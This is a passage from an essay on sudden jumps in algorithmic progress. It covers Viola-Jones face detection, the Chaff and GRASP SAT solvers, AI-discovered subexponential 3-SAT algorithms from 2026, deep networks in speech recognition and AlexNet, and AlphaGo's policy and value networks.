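The sum of the four pixels at the bottom right (5, 6, 8 and 9) is the 45 in the corner, minus the 6 for the top row and the 12 for the left column, plus the 1 that was subtracted twice, which gives 28. Summing any rectangle takes four look-ups, regardless of its size.

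A window of 24 by 24 pixels has more than 160,000 possible contrasts of this kind, too many to check. Viola and Jones chose a small number of them by boosting, a method Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1995. The computer first finds the contrast that best separates example faces from non-faces. It then gives more weight to the examples this contrast misclassified, finds the contrast that does best on the reweighted set, and repeats. The final detector is a weighted vote of the chosen contrasts.

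The largest saving comes from the cascade, a series of stages that a window must pass. The first stage uses only a couple of contrasts and discards any window that is obviously not a face. Later stages use more contrasts but process far fewer windows. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones pointed out that this requires an unusual kind of training, because each stage has to keep nearly all the faces but may let through many non-faces.

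Suppose a cascade has ten stages, and each keeps 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces that reach it. The whole cascade then keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces, but only 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, of the non-faces. In a picture with 500,000 windows, that leaves about three false alarms. The cascade also takes little computation, because it discards non-faces after an average of only 1.4 stages.

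Viola and Jones (2001) reported in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* that the finished detector processed 384-by-288-pixel images at 15 frames a second on an ordinary desktop processor, with accuracy comparable to the best earlier systems. It was about 15 times as fast as a leading neural-network detector of the time. If hardware speed doubled every two years, faster chips alone would have taken nearly eight years to give the same gain.

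Intel's free OpenCV software library soon included the Viola-Jones detector, so any programmer could use it. Nikon announced compact cameras that focus on faces in February 2005, four years after the technical report, and most large camera makers offered something similar by about 2007. Camera makers rarely disclosed their algorithms, so how many of these models used the Viola-Jones detector is uncertain. Neural networks have since replaced the detector in most products.

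Face detection in 2001 was closer to a niche than error-correcting codes were, although several research groups were already competing in it. The detector was less of a single invention than people often assume. Graphics programmers had used tables like the integral image since the 1980s, and boosting was six years old. Its contribution was to combine both with a cascade so that each made the others more useful. Face detection helped to sell cameras, but few people bought a camera only for that.

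### Logic solvers and chip design

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list. Each condition, or clause, requires at least one of several variables to have a particular value, as in "A is true or B is false". In 3-SAT, every clause involves three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

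SAT is useful to chip designers because they can turn questions about circuits into lists of clauses. To check that a redesigned circuit behaves like the original, an engineer writes both as clauses, gives them the same inputs, and adds a condition that their outputs differ. If a solver finds a solution, it includes an input that exposes a bug. If the solver shows there is no solution, the circuits are equivalent. Demand for such checks grew after a division error in Intel's Pentium chip cost the company $475 million in 1994.

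Since the early 1960s, most solvers have used a backtracking search. The solver sets a variable, works out which other values that forces, and continues until it satisfies every clause or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value, but it can run into the same contradiction again and again.

Suppose the clauses amount to three rules. If A and D are both true, E is true. If D is true, F is true. E and F can't both be true. The solver makes A true, sets 20 unrelated variables, and then makes D true. This forces both E and F to be true, which breaks the third rule. An ordinary solver makes D false and continues, but each time it changes one of the 20 unrelated variables, it may make D true again and hit the same contradiction, up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times.

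GRASP, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published in 1996, avoids this by clause learning. It traces the contradiction back to A and D and adds a clause that forbids making both true. It can then jump back to the point where it set A, skipping the 20 unrelated variables. The new clause applies for the rest of the search.

Five years later, Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues made this kind of search much faster with *Chaff*. Solvers spent most of their time checking which values each new choice forced. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its options have been ruled out, so Chaff watches two open options in each clause and doesn't check the clause until one of them is ruled out. In a clause with 50 variables, it can ignore changes to the other 48. It also doesn't need to update which options it watches when it backtracks.

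Chaff's rule for choosing the next variable takes just as little computation. Each possible value of each variable has a score, which rises whenever a newly learned clause includes it. Chaff periodically divides all the scores by a constant, so that recent clauses count for more. At each choice, it picks the value with the highest score among the variables it has not yet set. This concentrates the search on the part of the problem that has recently caused contradictions.

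Moskewicz and colleagues reported that Chaff was 10 to 100 times as fast as GRASP and other solvers on difficult problems, and credited "careful engineering of all aspects of the search". Sharad Malik, one of Chaff's designers, later wrote in *The Quest for Efficient Boolean Satisfiability Solvers* that solvers could handle problems with roughly 100 variables in 1986, 1,000 with GRASP in 1996 and 10,000 with Chaff in 2001.

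On a logarithmic scale, Chaff's tenfold increase in variables equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but it came after five years, so the discontinuity is five years. On a straight line through the first two points, which rises by 90 variables a year, the discontinuity would be 95 years. The logarithmic figure seems more sensible, but both are unreliable because the number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

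In the worst case, the best 3-SAT algorithms with a proven bound take about 1.31ⁿ steps for n variables, so a computer 100 times as fast could handle only about 17 more variables. Chaff's speed-up came with an increase of thousands of variables because real circuits are highly structured. Setting a few variables often determines most of the others, and a contradiction usually involves only a small part of the chip.

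Modern solvers combine several advances: the backtracking search of the early 1960s, the clause learning of 1996, Chaff's watching and scoring methods, and later techniques for simplifying a problem before the search starts. Clause learning is the best candidate for a central idea, but even in 1996 it was not the only way to handle problems with 1,000 variables. Malik's timeline lists the same figure for a rival method by the Swedish logician Gunnar Stålmarck.

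Chaff also entered an existing market. Its designers noted that GRASP and similar programs already had significant use in industry, and the problems they cited included microprocessor-verification tests by Velev and Bryant. After Chaff, chip companies used the faster solvers in many stages of design, and software companies including Microsoft used them to look for bugs. In 2017 Chaff's designers received an award at DAC, the main conference on chip-design software, for "seminal contributions to scalable Boolean satisfiability solving".

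The approximate dates for these methods are:

| | Publication | First advantage over the existing method | First paid use | Wide paid use | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo codes | 1993 | 1993, confirmed by 1995 | Late 1990s | Early to mid-2000s | About 10 years |
| Gallager's codes | 1962 | Mid-1990s | Early 2000s | Mid-2000s | More than 40 years |
| Viola-Jones face detection | 2001 | 2001 | 2005 at the latest, if cameras used it | About 2007 | About 6 years |
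| Clause learning | 1996 | 1996 | By 2001 | Early to mid-2000s | 5 to 10 years |

The methods with short lags ran on existing hardware and improved existing products. Gallager's codes also had a ready use in the 1960s, in space communication, but the hardware to run them was missing.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

All the practical solvers take exponential time in the worst case. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can avoid this. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm either.

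In October 2026 AI systems proved the hypothesis false by finding algorithms that take 2^o(n) steps. Here o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually stays below any fixed fraction of n, however small. The number of steps still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

OpenAI's version takes about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors, according to the theorist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The table gives the exponent as a share of n, using base-2 logarithms and generously assuming that the hidden constant is 1. The share is 1 for trying every combination and about 0.39 for the best earlier algorithms.

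| Number of variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.06 |

Even with this generous constant, the new algorithm would outperform the old ones only on problems far too large to write down, since the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

### How two AI systems found the algorithm

Anthropic and OpenAI reached the result separately, within days of each other. An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16 after producing 14 million tokens (pieces of text) with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's preprint, *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026), is dated October 17, with a revision dated October 25. Both proofs have versions for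 Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

Both algorithms count all the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists. Anthropic's algorithm expresses the count as one very large sum over a network of tables. Each pair of tables shares a string of bits, and only entries that agree on those bits contribute to the sum. The algorithm rewrites this agreement condition as a combination of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation when calculated in its own order. It then merges groups of tables and applies the same method to the merged network.

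Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains why the gain grows so slowly. Each level of the procedure squares the number of tables but divides the exponent, per shared bit, by only about 1.4. Going from 4 tables to 16, then 256, then 65,536 therefore reduces the exponent by less than a factor of three. This tradeoff produces the square root of log n in the running time.

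OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For the 3-SAT result, it approached Ryan Williams of MIT, who recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. The company did not pay them or ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Xu Yue (许悦, 2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. They planned a virtual review meeting by the end of the year and an in-person one in 2027.

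Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary one in November.

### A theoretical jump without a useful one

The 3-SAT result has not changed practical solving. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien used OpenAI's own parameters and found that the faster of its algorithm's two versions tries every combination on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The algorithm is therefore no faster than trying every combination on any problem that fits in a computer's memory.

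Majdoddin calculated the crossover point of Anthropic's algorithm, the problem size at which it overtakes the best existing ones. For counting solutions to problems with one clause per variable, an easy case, it was about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. He tightened the method, with Claude models doing much of the work, and reduced this to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, his improved estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

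The crossover point helps distinguish a theoretical advance from a useful one. The FFT and the 2026 algorithms both improved how the work grows with the size of the problem. But the FFT was four or five times faster even when calculating 64 frequencies by hand, and customers had records of thousands of readings. Chaff, the reverse of the 2026 result, did not improve the proven worst case but made real problems 10 to 100 times faster to solve.

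Ben Recht is harsher in *Galactus the Devourer* (2026). He argues that applied mathematicians often build a model of a practical problem, then solve puzzles about the model while "forgetting the problem we cared about in the first place", and that complexity theory is the best example. His criticism fits anyone who used the hypothesis as a guide to which SAT problems engineers could solve, but it is less fair to those who used the hypothesis for its main purpose, comparing the difficulty of problems.

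Even there, the damage is smaller than it first looked. For example, the new algorithms do not improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that a weaker hypothesis can support many of the old arguments in weaker form. This hypothesis rules out exponents such as n^0.99, which the new algorithms do not achieve. Whether 3-SAT has a truly fast algorithm, the P versus NP question, also remains open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

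Fortnow doubts that a practical descendant will appear, although early versions of an algorithm are often clumsy. He wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that such an algorithm "will never beat" clause learning on practical SAT problems. Majdoddin gave a more specific reason for doubt. He proved that, in his model of the computing resources required, no algorithm built on the same grid pattern as Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however well someone tunes it. A usable version would need to merge the tables in a different way that makes the exponent fall much faster as the network grows, and no known construction does this.

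## 2009 to 2016: deep neural networks in speech and image recognition

In 2009 speech and image recognition were established fields with conferences, public contests and products, but few people in either field used neural networks. By 2014 most did. Only the method was niche, so the case is mainly useful for understanding how a neglected approach can overtake well-developed ones.

### What researchers believed in 2009

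A neural network is deep if it has several hidden layers between its input and its output. Since the 1980s researchers had trained such networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error to find how much each weight contributed to it. But networks with many layers trained badly, and by the early 2000s most of the field had moved on to other methods. Koch and Peterson (2024) explain in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that training was slow on ordinary processors, could settle on a poor solution, and needed a lot of adjustment.

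Most computer vision researchers designed features by hand, such as measures of edges and texture, and trained a fairly simple program to use those features to classify pictures. Around 2012, a leading vision conference still rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, on the grounds that a network that learned everything from examples gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

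Speech recognition relied on Gaussian mixture models, a statistical method that had been standard for about 30 years. The method was good enough to sell, and from 2009 Google used it to transcribe voicemail (Beaufays, 2015, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*). Neural networks had less commercial use, though cash machines used them to read the digits on cheques (*Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017).

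Speech and image recognition therefore fail the first of the four tests, because neither was a niche. Deep neural networks pass it.

### Replacing one part of a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser of 2009 worked in three steps:

1. Cut the recording into short frames, typically one every hundredth of a second, and describe each frame by a few dozen numbers.
2. Score how well each frame fits each of several thousand states. A state is roughly a third of a speech sound with particular neighbours, such as the start of the "a" in "cat".
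3. Search for the sentence that best matches the scores, using a pronouncing dictionary and statistics on which words tend to follow which.

Gaussian mixtures scored the frames in step 2. A mixture represents the typical frames of one state as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and a frame scores well if it lies near the centre of a cluster. One Microsoft recogniser had 40 clusters for each of 9,304 states, or about 370,000 in all.

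The deep network replaced the mixtures, and the other steps stayed the same. The network typically received 11 frames at once, the current one and five on each side, and calculated how likely each state was given the sound. Step 3 requires the reverse, how likely the sound is given the state, so engineers divided each probability by the state's share of the training frames. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 40% and the start of an "f" 20%. If silence makes up 20% of the training frames and the start of an "f" 0.5%, the scores are 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = 2 and 0.20 ÷ 0.005 = 40. The sound fits the "f" much better, even though the network gave silence a higher probability.

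Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) gave several reasons why the network did better than the mixture model in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. A mixture assumes that each frame comes from a single cluster, so it models a frame poorly when two things happen at once. Each cluster also learns only from the few frames near it, whereas each weight in a network is set using much more of the data. Networks also make better use of neighbouring frames. But engineers still needed the old recogniser to match the training recordings to states, which provided the labelled examples for the new one.

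The revival began with a different idea, pretraining. Hinton's group in Toronto trained each layer in turn to model the patterns in its input without labels, then trained the whole network to recognise states. This seemed to solve the old difficulty of training many layers, but it mattered much less than people thought. On recorded phone calls, pretraining reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point. With enough labelled data and carefully chosen starting weights, ordinary backpropagation worked nearly as well.

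### Fewer errors on five speech tests

The table gives the main results that Hinton and colleagues collected from Microsoft, Google and IBM. The figures are word error rates, except for Bing, where they are sentence error rates.

| Test | Hours of training speech for the network | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard phone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
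| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The phone-call result in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) did the most to persuade other speech researchers. It was also the largest of the five gains, so it overstates the typical one.

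Microsoft's experiments on the phone calls indicate that depth contributed the most to that gain. A network with one hidden layer that received a single frame at a time got 29.4% of words wrong, which was worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding five frames on each side reduced this to 25.7%. Arranging the same number of weights, about 45 million, in seven hidden layers reduced it to 19.6%. Smaller refinements accounted for roughly the last percentage point of improvement.

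More data could have achieved a similar improvement. A Gaussian-mixture system trained on 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much, got 18.6% of words wrong on the same calls, though it also adapted to each speaker and processed each recording several times. Google's result suggests that the new method was useful even to a company with plenty of recordings. Its Gaussian-mixture system had far more than 5,870 hours of training speech, and the network still made 23% fewer errors.

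### Two years from the laboratory to the phone

In the summer of 2010, George Dahl, a Toronto student interning at Microsoft, worked on the Bing system with Dong Yu and Li Deng. By June 2012 Microsoft was using deep networks in a service that made audio and video recordings searchable. Knies's *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* describes the service as the first commercial product to use deep networks for speech. It made 10 to 20% fewer errors than the best Gaussian-mixture systems and took about 30% less processing time.

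Google followed within weeks. In August 2012, Vanhoucke announced in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* that the latest Android phones used a neural network for speech recognition, which reduced errors by over 20%. Microsoft switched its voice search for phones to a deep network in 2013, with 15% fewer word errors and twice the speed. Knies, in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*, quotes Yu as saying that most industrial speech recognisers used deep networks by then.

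Engineers had to make the networks faster before live services could use them. A deep network uses nearly all its weights for every frame, whereas a Gaussian-mixture system can skip most of its clusters. One version of the network took 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech. Engineers reduced this to 0.21 seconds, without losing accuracy, by storing each weight in eight bits and using special processor instructions.

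Deep networks took about three years, counting from 2010, to reach wide commercial use in speech recognition. But researchers had applied neural networks to speech in the late 1980s, and Vanhoucke described what followed as a "20-year dry-spell". He credited its end to larger collections of speech, more computing power, and a better understanding of how to scale the algorithms.

### How AlexNet recognised images

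Computer vision changed more abruptly and more publicly. The change came in the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, which had eight layers with adjustable weights, the first five of them convolutional.

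A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position the computer multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. With the two weights −1 and 1, for example, a row of pixels with brightness 2, 2, 2, 9, 9 gives 0, 0, 7, 0, so the filter responds only at the edge. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to decide in advance which patterns are important. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones and can respond to larger and more complicated shapes.

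Using the same filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights in total. Giving each of the layer's 290,400 outputs its own weight for every input value would have required about 44 billion.

Each unit added up its inputs and applied the rule f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Units that use this rule are called rectified units. Older units used a curve such as tanh, which flattens out for large totals. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the curve at every layer, and at a total of 5 the slope of tanh is only about 0.0002, so very little of the signal gets through. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for any positive total. In a test on small pictures, a network with rectified units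 reached the same training error six times faster than one with the older units.

AlexNet was also at risk of memorising its training pictures, since it had 60 million weights, or 50 per picture. To reduce this risk, Krizhevsky and his colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each training example. Because each of these units is missing half the time, the network can't depend on particular pairings and tends to learn features that are useful in many combinations. The team also trained the network on shifted and mirrored versions of the pictures.

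Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two graphics cards, which game players buy to draw scenes quickly. These cards do many simple calculations in parallel, and convolution consists almost entirely of such calculations. The network was too large for the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so each card held half the filters and the two exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

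### The 2012 ImageNet contest

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 15 million pictures. Averaging the five networks trained only on the contest's pictures gave an error of 16.4%, and a single one had an error of 18.2%.

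The winning errors without extra training pictures, from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and later contests, were:

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

For comparison, the better of two people who tried the task had an error of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winner's error was 2.25% (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). General-purpose AI models now handle photographs and speech alongside text.

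Other researchers switched quickly. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) found no deep-learning entries in the first two contests and only AlexNet in the third, but by 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network. Within about two years of the 2012 result, modified versions of AlexNet were also the best at locating each object in a picture, though some researchers had doubted that the result would carry over to other tasks like this one.

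### Dividing the credit

Little in AlexNet was new. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to that of LeNet, which LeCun had built in 1989, and argue that the key innovation was training it on graphics cards, though others had already trained neural networks this way. Andrew Ng and his students at Stanford had shown in the late 2000s that graphics cards could train neural networks much faster. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used them to train convolutional networks that won a contest for recognising traffic signs. AlexNet's advance was to train a much larger network on graphics cards and succeed on a much harder and more famous test.

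When their paper was reprinted in 2017, AlexNet's creators gave most of the credit to Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, whose ImageNet dataset they called the "essential missing ingredient". Earlier collections typically had tens of thousands of labelled pictures, too few to train a network of AlexNet's size. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) puts more weight on hardware, arguing that neural networks could not have reached this level without enough computing power, even if the data had existed earlier.

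All the teams in the contest had the same 1.2 million pictures, yet a single AlexNet had an error eight percentage points lower than the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed features. The data, though necessary, was therefore not sufficient. Training a slightly deeper version of AlexNet first on about 12 times as many pictures lowered the error only modestly, from 18.2% to 16.6%.

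The team also measured some design choices separately. Using two graphics cards instead of one, which allowed a larger network, reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 points. A method for balancing the strength of neighbouring filters lowered it by another 1.2, and a change in how the network summarised nearby results lowered it by 0.3. Even if these effects add up, they account for only about a third of the eight-point lead. The rest came from the large convolutional network itself and the techniques that made it trainable.

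The effect of hardware is harder to separate because hardware determined how large a network anyone could try. Hinton and colleagues estimated that graphics cards made training speech networks 10 to 100 times faster. If the same was true for AlexNet, its training run of five or six days would have taken between two months and a year and a half on ordinary processors. A group might have managed one such run, but not the many trials needed to find a good design.

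Later studies of algorithmic progress mostly cover the years after 2012. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes about 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and a 2016 network to better algorithms and 29% to more compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold over the following seven years. It did not estimate how much compute AlexNet had saved over earlier systems, though it described the saving as significant.

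Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning won because it "uniquely benefited" from large datasets and better chips, not because of a major intellectual advance. They are mostly right about AlexNet's ingredients, but the ability to benefit from more data and compute is a property of the algorithm, and the hand-designed methods lacked it. AlexNet still does poorly on the second test, which requires the advance to be a single method. ImageNet was available and several groups were already training networks on graphics cards, so someone else would probably have had a similar success within a year or two.

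### Why AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity

AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. This is below the project's ten-year minimum for even a moderate discontinuity. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, then by 9.4 points the next year, to AlexNet's 16.4%. The second drop would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate, so AlexNet was about three years ahead by this measure.

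A straight line is a poor model for error rates, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which gave four years, and with the reciprocal of the error, which gave six. Using the more famous 15.3% error rate raises the estimates to about three and a half years for the straight line, five for the logarithm and seven for the reciprocal, which doesn't change the conclusion.

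The length of the trend is a bigger problem. The contest had run only twice before, so the "previous rate" comes from a single year's change. The 2012 runner-up, which used the older methods, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so those methods had gained only about one point a year since 2010. At that pace they would have needed about ten more years to reach 16.4% on a linear trend, or nearly 13 on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is just as unreliable, partly because the categories changed between contests. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also stresses how short the trend was. A jump of ten years is therefore possible but not established.

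Opinion changed abruptly for reasons this measure doesn't capture. A general learning method had beaten specialists' hand-designed features by a wide margin on a test the specialists accepted. AlexNet's creators also wrote that their results should improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are the processors on graphics cards). This prediction proved correct. The winning entry's error rate fell by about 9% in the year before AlexNet and by about 40% a year on average in the three years after it. The proportional improvements in 2014 and 2015 were both larger than AlexNet's.

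### Acquisitions, hiring and first products

Technology companies hired deep learning researchers and bought their startups before the researchers had much to sell. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton formed DNNresearch, a company with no products, and auctioned it in December 2012. Google won with a reported bid of $44 million and announced the purchase in March 2013. Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to run a new AI laboratory. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that combined deep networks with learning by trial and error, for a reported £400 million. Baidu, the Chinese search company, hired Ng a few months later.

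Within months, in 2013, Google was using a network of the same kind to let people search their own photographs for things like "sunset" without labelling them first. By 2017, according to AlexNet's creators, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and many other companies were using deep networks widely.

Most of these uses were free features of products that earned money in other ways, so it is hard to say when they became commercially viable. Microsoft's recording search is a clearer case because it was a service for business customers. Microsoft released it more widely in September 2014 as part of its Azure cloud. The chip maker Nvidia also had paying customers. Its sales to data centres rose from $339 million in the year to January 2016 to $830 million in the following year, though not all of those chips ran neural networks.

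The case for causation, the fourth test, is weaker for speech than for images. Apple launched its voice assistant Siri in 2011 using older methods and moved it to neural networks only in 2014, so voice assistants were already a mass-market product before the switch. Deep networks made them less frustrating to use and may have helped make devices such as Amazon's Echo speaker practical. Searching unlabelled photographs had barely worked before deep networks. The older methods were improving by one or two points a year, so customers would probably have waited much longer for usable photo search without the new approach.

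## 2016 to 2026: Go programs and protein structure prediction

Google's DeepMind applied deep neural networks to two much smaller fields, protein structure prediction and programs that play the board game Go. In both, the best scores soon rose well above the earlier trend. But DeepMind also brought more researchers, money and computing power than either field had previously had, so the rise may owe as much to the added effort as to the new methods.

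### Monte Carlo tree search

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every line of play. Chess programs, which face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, traditionally looked several moves ahead and then scored the position with rules, such as adding up the value of the remaining pieces. Nobody managed to write good scoring rules for Go, where the value of a stone can depend on a fight 50 moves later.

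In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom described Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing it out to the end many times. In the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a widely used formula for choosing which moves to examine. The program repeats four steps thousands of times before each move:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves it has already examined. At each point, take the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n). Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is how many of those tries ended in a win, N is the number of tries of all moves from that position, and c sets how much to explore.
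2. On reaching a position it has not examined, add that position to the tree.
3. Finish the game with quick, largely random moves.
4. Record the win or loss for every move along the path.

Suppose c is 1, and the program has won 36 of 60 tries with one move and 5 of 10 with another. The first move scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, and the second scores 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15. The program tries the second move next, because ten games are too few to rule it out. As tries accumulate, the exploration term shrinks and the program concentrates on the moves that win most often.

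Differences in Go strength can be measured by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start, with one stone making up for roughly one amateur rank. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware accounted for around half of that. The trend includes the effect of a major new method introduced in 2006. Progress was also uneven. In one series of matches against young trainee players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but it didn't fall at all over another three-year period.

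Computer Go was clearly a niche. According to Grace, individuals or pairs wrote most of the leading programs, and university groups wrote the rest.

### AlphaGo's policy and value networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two convolutional networks, which read the board as a 19-by-19 picture.

The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, and it predicted the player's actual move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier predictor. The search multiplies each move's exploration bonus by this probability. An untried move with a probability of 40% gets 40 times the bonus of one with 1%, so the program spends little time on hopeless moves.

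The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position without playing it out. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself. Successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share a result, so a network trained on whole games tended to memorise those games. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the network's estimate with the result of one quick playout.

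AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the victory over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength".

DeepMind also tested versions of AlphaGo with parts missing. It rated them on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games, and treated that lead as roughly one stone.

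| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Many machines, with 176 graphics cards | 3,140 |
| One machine, with eight graphics cards | 2,890 |
| The same machine, without the value network | 2,416 |
| The same machine, without the policy network | 2,077 |
| The same machine, without either network | 1,457 |
| One machine, with one graphics card and both networks | 2,181 |
| Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program | 1,929 |

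On one machine, AlphaGo's two networks together added more than 1,400 points, or about six stones. But with one graphics card instead of eight, AlphaGo was only about one stone stronger than Crazy Stone. The networks needed far more calculation than random playouts did, and older programs had no good way to use graphics cards, so the method and the hardware were each much less useful without the other.

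Two researchers at Facebook also combined a policy network with tree search in a program called Darkforest, which by January 2016 came close to the best of the older programs. AlphaGo differed in its value network, its self-play and the scale of the project. Brundage argued that the earlier trend reflected small teams with little data and hardware, so forecasters should have expected some jump once a large laboratory took an interest.

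### How far ahead of the trend?

AlphaGo Zero, a new version published in October 2017, started from random play, used no human games and combined the two networks into one. It won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. OpenAI calculated that training AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

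In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, estimated how far all this was ahead of schedule. He was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects abrupt jumps. Christiano's first estimate was in stones:

1. In 2012 the best programs played at four or five dan, a strong amateur rank.
2. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger about four years later. At one stone a year, that was barely ahead of the trend, and extra computing power during play explained about one of the stones.
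3. DeepMind's best later system gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend.
4. Compute explained about three of those, leaving a lead of perhaps six years. He was confident of about five.

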